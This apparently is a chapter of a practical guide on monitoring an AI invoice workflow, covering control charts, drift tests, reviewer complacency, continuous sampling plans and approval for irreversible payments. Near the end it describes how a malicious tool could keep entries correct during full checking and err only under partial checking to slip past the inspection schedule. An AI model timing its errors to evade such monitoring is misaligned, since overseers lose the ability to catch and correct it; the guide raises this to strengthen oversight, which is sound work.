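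Some invoices are harder than others, and a chart can allow for this just as surgical charts allow for the risk of each patient. If p is the usual error rate for that kind of invoice, and the firm wants to detect a tripling of the odds of an error, the weights are

wrong entry: ln(3/(1 + 2p)); correct entry: −ln(1 + 2p).

For a month-end invoice with a usual error rate of 10%, an error adds 0.92 and a correct entry subtracts 0.18. For an ordinary invoice with a usual rate of 1.5%, an error adds 1.07 and a correct entry subtracts 0.03. These weights make a busy month end much less likely to cause a false alarm.

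The firm can use the same weights for its probe set, with a separate p for each probe invoice. Repeated runs of the same invoice aren't independent evidence, so the threshold should come from a simulation. A program can draw whole mornings at random from the baseline period, string them together into artificial years and find the threshold that gives an acceptable number of alarms.

When monitoring resumes after a repair, the bookkeeper can start the score at half the threshold to detect a failed repair sooner. In the chapter's example, this head start shortens the average detection delay from 10.4 observations to 6.4, while the average time between false alarms drops only from 465 observations to 430.

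### Comparing old and new data

Control charts for errors need audited results, but the firm can compare old and new invoices, or old and new outputs, without knowing the right answers. It can use a two-sample test to check whether two sets of data could plausibly come from the same distribution.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares one number at a time, such as the invoice amount or the length of the text. For every value z, it takes the share of old invoices at or below z and the share of new ones, and finds the largest difference:

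D = max |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|.

With 2,000 baseline invoices and 100 new ones, the difference has to reach about 14 percentage points to be significant at the 5% level. With 2,000 new ones, about four points are enough. If the firm tests 32 features separately, the Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by 32, so the difference in each feature has to be significant at about the 0.16% level.

Maximum mean discrepancy compares many features together. For text, a program first converts each invoice into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. It then calculates

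average similarity among old invoices + average similarity among new invoices − 2 × average similarity between old and new.

The result is close to zero if the two sets are alike. A permutation test then checks whether the result is larger than expected by chance.

Another method trains a classifier on half the data to tell old invoices from new ones, then tests it on the other half. If the test half contains 100 old and 100 new invoices, guessing would get about 100 right, and 113 or more would be significant at the 5% level. The classifier can also list the invoices it most confidently labels as new, and the bookkeeper can check those entries first to find out quickly whether the change is causing errors.

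*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared these methods on two sets of small images, altered in various ways. The best approach compared the outputs of a classifier already trained to label the images, rather than the images themselves. The nearest equivalent for the invoice firm is to compare how often the workflow assigned each account code last month and this month. The classifiers trained to separate old data from new helped to describe a change and judge whether it was harmful.

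That study didn't include text and is now mainly of historical interest. *Model Equality Testing*, one of the methods for checking hosted models, applied maximum mean discrepancy to text, but it compared answers to the same prompts. New invoices vary much more, so a test on them will probably need more data to detect a change of similar size.

A control chart can also monitor the inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* simulated two months of medical images at the invoice firm's volume of 100 a day. The method could detect a switch from adult to child chest X-rays or from one hospital dataset to another. These are large changes, comparable to a firm receiving invoices in another language.

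### Adaptive windows

Someone who compares this week with the baseline has to decide how many recent results to include. A short window contains little evidence, while a long one mixes results from before and after the change. ADWIN, which Bifet and Gavaldà introduced in 2007, adjusts the window automatically:

1. It adds each new result to a window of recent results.
2. It tries many ways of splitting the window into an older part and a newer part, and compares their averages.
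3. If the averages differ by more than a limit based on the size of both parts and the variation in the window, it signals a change and drops the older results.
4. If none of the splits shows such a difference, the window keeps growing.

ADWIN doesn't require the firm to specify the old or new error rate, but it needs a lot of data. To detect a rise from 2% to 6% with ADWIN's usual kind of limit and a false alarm setting of 5%, the firm would need about 1,850 audits before the change and as many after it. At five audits a day, the audits after the change would take a year and a half. A longer record from before the change would reduce the number needed afterwards, but the CUSUM would still be much faster because the firm has set it to detect a specific change. ADWIN is better suited to signals that a program can collect for every entry, such as whether the entry passed an exact check.

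### Tests that allow continuous checking

An ordinary test is also misleading if the bookkeeper keeps rerunning it on all her audits so far until the result is significant. If nothing has changed and she tests at the 5% level 20 times as the audits accumulate, she has about a 25% chance of at least one false alarm, and that chance rises with further testing.

Sequential tests avoid this, and a bet is a helpful way to understand them. The bookkeeper starts with an imaginary €1 and bets against the claim that the error rate is at most 2%. Every wrong entry multiplies her money by 3 (0.06/0.02), and every correct entry multiplies it by 0.959 (0.94/0.98). If the error rate is exactly 2%, the average multiplier is

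0.02 × 3 + 0.98 × 0.959 = 1,

so she can't expect to make money. If the rate is lower, she can expect to lose.

This kind of running total is called a test martingale, and its value at any time is an e-value. If the claim is true, the chance that the total *ever* reaches €20 is at most 1 in 20, by Ville's inequality. She can therefore check the total after every audit, stop when she likes and still have at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the workflow.

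The logarithm of her money is the CUSUM score without the rule that keeps it from falling below zero. The method's main weakness is that, without this rule, losses build up during a long good period and delay the detection of a later change. After 200 audits at a 2% error rate, she would typically have about two cents left. If the rate then rose to 6%, she would need about 140 audits just to get back to €1. She could restart the bet every month, but the 5% limit would then apply to each month separately. A CUSUM reacts faster after a long good period, but it will eventually raise a false alarm.

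Sequential tests can also ignore harmless changes. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues that a monitor should warn only when performance gets substantially worse, and should allow continuous checking without extra false alarms. Its tests compare the error rate in use with the original rate plus a tolerance. If the invoice firm can tolerate a 3% error rate, the bookkeeper bets against "at most 3%" instead. A rise from 2% to 2.5% then has at most a 5% chance of ever causing an alarm. However, the test takes longer to detect a rise to 6%, needing about 270 audits even if the rise happens on the first day.

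Two later papers propose ways to reduce the need for right answers. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) uses estimated errors in place of known ones and raises an alarm when high estimates become significantly more common. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) applies prediction-powered inference, the method for combining judge scores with audits, to continuous monitoring. The second approach is safer for the invoice firm because error estimates made without fresh right answers can miss concept drift.

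Both papers monitor the running risk, which is the average error rate since monitoring began. If a workflow's error rate is 2% over the first 1,000 audits and then rises to 6%, the running average takes another 333 audits to pass 3%, and the test has nothing to detect until then. A firm that uses this method should restart the average regularly.

### When none of the detectors worked

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested whether such detectors could warn of failures in long conversations. GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B each had 30 conversations of 100 turns, in which they had to keep track of things such as a budget ledger or warehouse stock. A program calculated the right answer at every turn.

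When the models worked from the full conversation, their accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. This happened even when the questions never got harder. When the software replaced the history with a correct summary of the current balances, accuracy over turns 21 to 100 was 65% to 71%.

Şenol also calculated quality scores that don't need the right answer. For GPT-4o-mini, consistency (how often repeated answers agreed) fell only from 0.79 to 0.64, long after most of the accuracy had gone. Stability (how similar the wording was) rose from 0.94 to 0.98. A model that reasons from a wrong balance can give the same wrong answer every time. A firm that monitored only these scores might have concluded that the model was becoming more reliable.

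The detectors, which included CUSUM, EWMA and ADWIN, had to pass three evaluations:

- **Detecting the early collapse.** They failed because accuracy fell before they had a normal period with which to compare it.
- **Detecting planned increases in difficulty.** Here the models had the correct summary, so the collapse didn't interfere. A CUSUM on accuracy detected 6 of 18 changes for Llama and 1 of 18 for Gemma. A simple limit on the coherence score detected 11 and 16, but also raised alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 conversations without a planned change.
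- **Giving a warning before accuracy fell.** A few alarms on other scores came earlier than the alarm on accuracy, but the pattern didn't hold across models.

ADWIN initially raised no alarms because its code lacked part of the formula for the limit. Correcting the code didn't change the conclusions, but sabotage validation would probably have exposed the mistake.

Part of the failure was due to the small amount of data. Şenol derives the smallest fall in accuracy that a single comparison can reliably detect:

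δ = (z_(1−α)σ₀ + z_βσ₁) ÷ √n.

Here σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of a single result before and after the change, n is the number of results, and the z values depend on the accepted false alarm rate α and the required chance of detection β. With 20 results, a usual accuracy of 80%, a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, the smallest detectable fall in accuracy is 24 percentage points. Pooling six conversations reduces this to ten points, and pooling 18 reduces it to five. By the same formula, the invoice firm needs about 116 audits for a single comparison of 2% with 6%. If it runs the same workflow in several offices, it can pool their audits, though this will hide a fault that affects only one office.

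The models are old, the tasks involve only arithmetic and tracking quantities, and Şenol calculated some of the scores for GPT-4o-mini alone. The collapse also shouldn't affect a workflow that starts a new session for each invoice. The results are still strong evidence against treating consistent answers as correct.

### Input changes that performance figures missed

The opposite happened with chest X-rays during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the inputs changed clearly but measured performance changed little. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied 239,235 X-rays from a Canadian hospital group and a model that looked for 14 conditions. They measured performance as the chance that the model ranks a patient with a condition above one without it, averaged over the conditions, and this stayed about the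 same through the first wave of the pandemic. A maximum mean discrepancy test on the images and the model's outputs detected the change in the inputs, though with a delay.

Kore and colleagues conclude that performance figures are a poor way to detect input changes. That is true, but a firm that mainly cares about correct entries may not need to act on a change that leaves accuracy intact. They consider an input alarm most useful when correct answers are slow or expensive to get, because it indicates when a new evaluation is worth paying for. At the invoice firm, an alarm could trigger a week of 20 audits a day instead of five.

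The averages also hid some changes in performance. When the researchers changed the mix of hospital sites, overall scores moved by less than 3%, but scores for individual conditions moved more. This is another reason to track error rates separately for each kind of invoice, although each group will then have fewer audits.

The input test needed a lot of data. With 500 images in each set, it never found a significant difference, even when the researchers greatly increased the share of male patients. With 4,000, it detected a 40% increase. The invoice firm would need 40 working days to collect 4,000 new invoices. Sensitivity also varied in ways the researchers couldn't explain. The test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it needed a 30% increase in patients over 65. A test that detects one kind of change may therefore miss another of the same size.

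### A workflow that was bad from the start

A test that compares a workflow with its own past can't detect an error rate that has always been too high. If the invoice workflow has made errors on 6% of entries since its first day, 6% becomes the baseline. A Shewhart chart with 100 checks a day would then have an upper limit of about 13 errors. Two-sample tests would show that this month's outputs resemble last month's, and ADWIN would keep extending its window.

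The firm can partly solve this by setting up the CUSUM with the error rate it is willing to accept instead of the rate it measured in the trial. If it can accept 40 wrong entries a month, it uses 2% as the normal rate. A workflow that has always had a 6% error rate will then trigger an alarm after about 129 audits, just as if it had recently got worse.

As in the trial, this works only for errors that the bookkeeper recognises. To find a mistake that she and the workflow both make, such as booking one supplier's repairs as new equipment, the firm needs someone else to work out the right entries independently. An outside accountant could do this for a random sample once a year.

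## How human review weakens, and how to reduce it safely

Audits, control charts and approvals all rely on a reviewer who can recognise a wrong entry. The reviewer's attention can decline over time, as can the workflow's accuracy, so a firm that wants to reduce checking needs to know how well the reviewer still catches errors.

### Why success erodes checking

At a 2% error rate, a bookkeeper who audits five invoices a day finds an error about once every ten working days. Finding each one takes her about 50 checks, or two and a half hours. If she approved every entry without reading it, she would be right 98% of the time, and she might not hear about the errors for weeks. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI for *Looks Fine to Me*. One of them said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

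The firm's records may not reveal the decline, because a reviewer who catches fewer errors also reports fewer. Suppose the workflow's error rate rises from 2% to 6% while the share of errors she catches falls from 90% to 30%. She records 1.8% of entries as wrong both before and after, so a control chart of her results would not detect the change. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that review which can't keep up with AI agents may become a reflex long before any failure gets through.

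### Experiments on automation complacency

Automation complacency is poor monitoring of a system that a person has come to rely on. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people used a flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system checked for malfunctions, and they had to notice any that it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant, either low or high, for some participants and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

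After about 20 minutes, people using a system with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people using one whose reliability varied. But when monitoring was their only task, participants noticed failures very efficiently, whether or not reliability varied.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of this research, also concludes that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't eliminate it. The review finds that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of looking for other evidence. This bias can affect teams as well as individuals.

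Telling the bookkeeper to be more careful is therefore unlikely to be enough. A better first step is to give her a half hour for audits alone, with no phone calls, instead of having her approve entries between other jobs. The evidence for this comes from short laboratory sessions, and her attention may still decline over months of the same work.

### People who review AI agents

Dissanayake and colleagues also tested how well 36 people supervised a programming agent. Each participant completed six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made the automatic checks fail in two, and was wrong but passed the checks in the other two.

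Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. In 79% of the tasks where they didn't fix the defect, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They did more than run the required check in 65 of the 71 tasks, but only 35 tasks included a targeted check that produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. The bookkeeper could similarly add up an invoice's totals again and miss an error in the account code.

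A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed one task correctly in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

Advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, while experience with AI agents made no clear difference. The groups were small, but the result is a good reason to have an experienced bookkeeper, rather than whoever set up the workflow, audit the invoices.

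Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a larger experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request for permission with a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected it 13.6% of the time overall, but about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

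Anthropic published the comparison to support making the classifier the default. The testers had little to lose in a test environment, so people protecting their own files might catch more. Those who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Still, a catch rate of 14% is so low that the firm shouldn't assume its own approvals work without testing them. A classifier that looks for destructive commands can't replace the bookkeeper's review, because it isn't designed to catch a wrong account code.

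### Two readings of Anthropic's usage figures

Data from ordinary use are harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervised Claude Code as they gained experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.

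The favourable reading is that experienced users check in a better way, by watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong instead of approving every small step. Anthropic prefers this explanation, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also interprets the figures as showing that oversight has changed form rather than disappeared.

The less favourable reading is that many users have stopped checking what Claude Code does. It required approval by default at the time of the study, and people may have turned this off because the requests annoyed them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

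The data don't include the errors that users missed, so they can't show which of these readings is correct. More interruptions don't necessarily mean that users catch more errors. By Claude's own classification, 32% of interruptions supplied missing context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which require more input.

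The comparison may also partly reflect who kept using the product. It includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by early 2026 was an unusually heavy user. These users may have supervised the agent differently from the start. To settle the question, researchers would have to place known errors in the work that new and experienced users review and count how many each group caught.

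Even if the favourable reading is right for programmers, it doesn't apply to an unattended invoice workflow, because nobody is watching it. Anthropic adds that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before release. Checking an account code, however, takes about as much expertise as choosing one.

### Measuring and improving the reviewer

The firm can measure its reviewer the way Anthropic measured its testers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends testing the quality of oversight empirically. The firm could tell the bookkeeper that some entries in her queue will contain deliberate errors, then add one such entry a day. A program has to remove these entries before they reach the ledger.

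If she catches 12 of 20 deliberate errors in a month, her estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from 36% to 81%. The deliberate errors should be as varied and hard to spot as real ones. They also give her an error to find every day instead of every two weeks, which may help her stay attentive.

A reviewer should learn which defects she missed. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their results from the first. Practice may explain some of this improvement.

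A better interface may not help reviewers much. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that a new interface helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy. Agents may also check their own work less over time. In *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (2026), the share of tasks in which agents did so fell from 83% in the first ten tasks to 68% in later ones. Their rate of wrong or missing answers didn't rise, but a firm that relies on self-checks should make sure they still happen.

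### Letting results determine the amount of review

In 1943, Harold Dodge published a rule for factory inspectors that reduces checking only while the results are good. It is called a continuous sampling plan:

1. Check every output until i in a row are right.
2. Then check only a random fraction f of the outputs.
3. At the first error, return to checking everything.

The reviewer corrects every error she finds. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, gives the formulas for how the plan performs. If each output has the same probability p of being wrong, full checking lasts on average for

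u = [1 − (1 − p)^i] ÷ [p(1 − p)^i]

outputs, and partial checking lasts for v = 1/(fp). The average share of outputs checked is therefore

F = (u + fv) ÷ (u + v) = f ÷ [f + (1 − f)(1 − p)^i],

and the share of all outputs that leave with an error is p(1 − F).

Suppose the invoice firm chooses i = 50 and f = 10%. At a 2% error rate, the bookkeeper checks every entry for an average of 87 invoices, then one in ten for the next 500, so she checks about 137 of 587, or 23%. At a 6% error rate, full checking lasts for 351 invoices and partial checking for 167, so she checks 71% of invoices.

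| Error rate before review | Share checked | Share leaving wrong | Wrong entries left in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | 0.8% | 17 |
| 2% | 23% | 1.5% | 31 |
| 4% | 46% | 2.2% | 43 |
| 6% | 71% | 1.7% | 35 |
| 10% | 96% | 0.4% | 9 |

When the workflow's error rate triples from 2% to 6%, the share of entries still wrong after review rises only from 1.5% to 1.7%, because the bookkeeper checks many more entries. That share is highest, at 2.2%, when the workflow's error rate is about 4.1%. Dodge called this maximum the average outgoing quality limit.

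The plan takes more time than a daily audit of five invoices. At three minutes per check, the bookkeeper spends an average of 70 minutes a day on review at a 2% error rate, and about three and a half hours at 6%. But the plan removes errors as well as measuring them, and the firm doesn't have to decide each month whether to trust the workflow more.

If the bookkeeper checks 10% of entries (f = 10%), an average of nine wrong entries get through before the bookkeeper finds one, whatever the error rate. Those nine get through over about a week at a 2% error rate, and within two days at 6%.

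A very long period of full checking is a warning. At a 2% error rate, there is only about a 4% chance that the bookkeeper will check 200 invoices without seeing 50 correct entries in a row. At a 6% error rate, the chance is 59%. The firm could therefore treat two days of full checking without such a run as an alarm, instead of letting her correct a failing workflow indefinitely.

### Gentler versions of the plan

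Under the original plan, a 2% error rate returns the bookkeeper to full checking about once every six working days. Hryniewicz considers these frequent switches the plan's weakest point. Dodge and Torrey's later version resumes full checking only after two errors close together. If the settings stay the same and full checking resumes when a second error appears within the next 50 sampled invoices, the bookkeeper would check 16% of entries at a 2% error rate and 56% at 6%. After checking, 1.7% and 2.7% of entries would still be wrong, so the later plan saves work but reacts less strongly to a real decline in accuracy.

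Another version of the plan also checks the next four outputs after an error, to catch a sudden failure. Multi-level plans reduce checking in stages, for example from every invoice to half of them, then a quarter, then a tenth. They suit a firm that has finished its trial but doesn't want to go straight from 100 checks a day to ten.

### What the plan assumes

Dodge's figures depend above all on the reviewer catching every error in the entries she checks. If she catches only 60%, the error rate she records is lower than the real one, so the rule has her check fewer entries. At a true error rate of 6%, she would check 41% of entries instead of 71%, and 4.5% of all entries would still be wrong after review instead of 1.7%. If she caught only 14% of errors, about the same share as Anthropic's testers, she would check 14% of entries and the error rate would fall only from 6% to 5.9%.

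The plan also gives her a reason to overlook an error, because each one she reports sends her back to checking everything. The firm should therefore keep adding deliberate errors to her queue, but leave them out of the count that triggers full checking.

The formulas also assume a process "in statistical control", which Derman, Johns and Lieberman, in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, define as a constant probability of error with independent results. Drift breaks the first condition, and a batch of difficult invoices from one supplier breaks the second. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that a limit still exists without these conditions, but it is different from Dodge's. When each output has the same chance of selection during partial checking, it is

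(1 − f) ÷ (1 + if),

or 15% for the invoice firm. To reach this limit, an attacker would keep every entry correct during full checking and make every entry wrong as soon as partial checking began. The bookkeeper would check 50 correct entries and then catch the tenth wrong one on average, so nine of every 60 entries would get through. Ordinary drift is unlikely to follow her inspection schedule so closely, but the example shows why the plan isn't enough against a malicious tool.

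The figures are also long-run averages. In simulations, Mayureesawan found them to be very good approximations for production runs of at least 2,000 items, or one month of invoices. A firm with five invoices a week would take almost eight years to reach 2,000.

### Events that restart the trial

A clean record applies only to the workflow that produced it. When the firm changes an important part of that workflow, the bookkeeper should return to full checking and restart her count from zero, even if she has found no errors for months. The table lists the tests to run first.

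| Event | What may go wrong | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The model fails on invoices that the old version got right | Archived invoices, through both versions |
| New prompt | An instruction that fixes one kind of invoice harms another | The probe set, plus cases that nobody used to write the prompt |
| New or updated tool | The tool omits data or reports errors differently | Deliberate faults, then live runs with approval |
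| New data source | A second mailbox brings unfamiliar suppliers and layouts | Shadow runs on the new source |
| New permission | The workflow can make mistakes that were impossible before | Live runs with approval for every use of the permission |
| Larger scale | Errors, session lengths and review work all increase | A full-length session and a new calculation of acceptable errors |

The firm should run a new trial even after small prompt edits, since a single added line made Claude Code worse in April 2026. The earlier record can still justify a shorter trial if the change is narrow, but the firm should set the trial's length before seeing the new results.

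Growth in volume is easy to overlook because no part of the workflow changes. If the firm grows from 100 to 400 invoices a day, a steady 2% error rate produces 160 wrong entries a month instead of 40. To stay at 40, the firm needs an error rate of 0.5%, and the original 149 clean runs are too few to show that the workflow meets it. Each return to full review would also mean checking four times as many invoices, which would take the bookkeeper about 20 hours of work a day.

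### What to do after an alarm

An alarm may be false, but the firm should treat it as real until someone has checked. The order of the steps matters because wrong entries keep accumulating during the investigation, and a hasty repair can destroy evidence of the cause.

1. **Hold the outputs.** The workflow can continue to draft entries, but nothing should reach the ledger or trigger a payment. The bookkeeper can enter a day's invoices by hand in five hours. If the alarm suggests an attack, such as an unknown email recipient, the firm should stop the workflow completely and cancel its access to other systems. Someone should save the logs, prompt and stored memory before changing anything.
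2. **Find when the change began.** The control chart gives a rough date, which the bookkeeper can compare with the record of new versions, suppliers and rules. She should also look for the earliest example of the new error. If the workflow has started to enter net amounts instead of gross ones, a program can search old entries for the first case.
3. **Re-check what passed since then.** She should begin with payments that the bank can still stop, then check the kinds of invoice in which the errors appeared. The estimated date may be late, so she should also check some entries from before it.
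4. **Revert.** The firm returns the model, prompt, tools and settings to the last combination that passed the tests, and removes any notes the workflow stored after the change. If the cause is a new tax rule, the firm has to update the workflow instead, since the old version would be wrong too.
5. **Test again.** The restored workflow first processes the invoices that failed, then the probe set. If it passes, the bookkeeper resumes full checking on live invoices.

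Re-checking can take more time than any other step. With five audits a day, the earlier control chart took an average of 26 working days to detect a rise in the error rate to 6%. By then, the workflow would have processed 2,600 invoices, which would take 130 hours to check. The firm can instead run them through the old version on a test copy and have the bookkeeper check only the entries on which the two versions disagree. If the old version makes 2% errors and the new one 6%, they can disagree on at most 8% of the invoices, or 208, which would take about ten hours to check. The comparison will miss any error that both versions make.

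If reverting doesn't lower the error rate, the firm has probably blamed the wrong change. After a successful revert, it can reintroduce the recent changes one at a time on the test copy to find the cause.

### Actions that should keep approval

How much the firm can safely reduce review also depends on whether it can undo a mistake. The bookkeeper can correct an account code in a minute if she finds the error before the firm closes its monthly accounts. The firm can reverse a payment only while the bank can still stop it, and it can't take back an email it has sent to a supplier.

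In the sessions it studied in 2026, Anthropic rated harm on a scale from 0 to 10 that reflects this difference. Overwriting a temporary file on the user's own computer scored 0, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. The invoice firm can similarly divide its workflow's actions by what it would take to undo them:

- **Easy to undo:** drafting an entry or changing an account code. These can run unattended under a sampling plan.
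- **Possible to undo for a limited time:** scheduling a payment to a known account. These can run unattended if the firm delays the final step and someone checks during the delay.
- **Impossible or very expensive to undo:** paying a new bank account, deleting original invoices or sending confidential data outside the firm. These should always require approval.

A clean record isn't enough to justify removing approval from the last group, because such actions are usually too rare for the record to prove much. Suppose the firm makes ten payments a month to new bank accounts, averaging €20,000 each. After two years without an error, it has 240 clean cases, but the error rate could still be as high as 1.2%. At that rate, the firm would lose about €2,500 a month on average, while a five-minute phone call for each payment would take 50 minutes a month. A longer record would lower the 1.2% limit,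 but it wouldn't protect the firm from a fraudster who hasn't targeted it before.

Perhaps only a few actions need this treatment. In its study of agent use, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of actions taken through its API appeared irreversible. Claude classified the actions from limited information, and the share will differ in other workflows. But if the invoice firm requires approval only for such actions, the bookkeeper will see a few important requests a week instead of 100 routine ones a day.

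The bookkeeper can still approve those few without thinking, so approval should require independent evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes a feature of Amazon's Bedrock Agents that hands control back to a person, who can change the details or add information before the action goes ahead. The invoice firm could do the same for new bank accounts. The payment screen would leave the account number blank instead of showing it with an "approve" button, and the bookkeeper would have to call the supplier on a phone number already in the firm's records and type in the account number herself.
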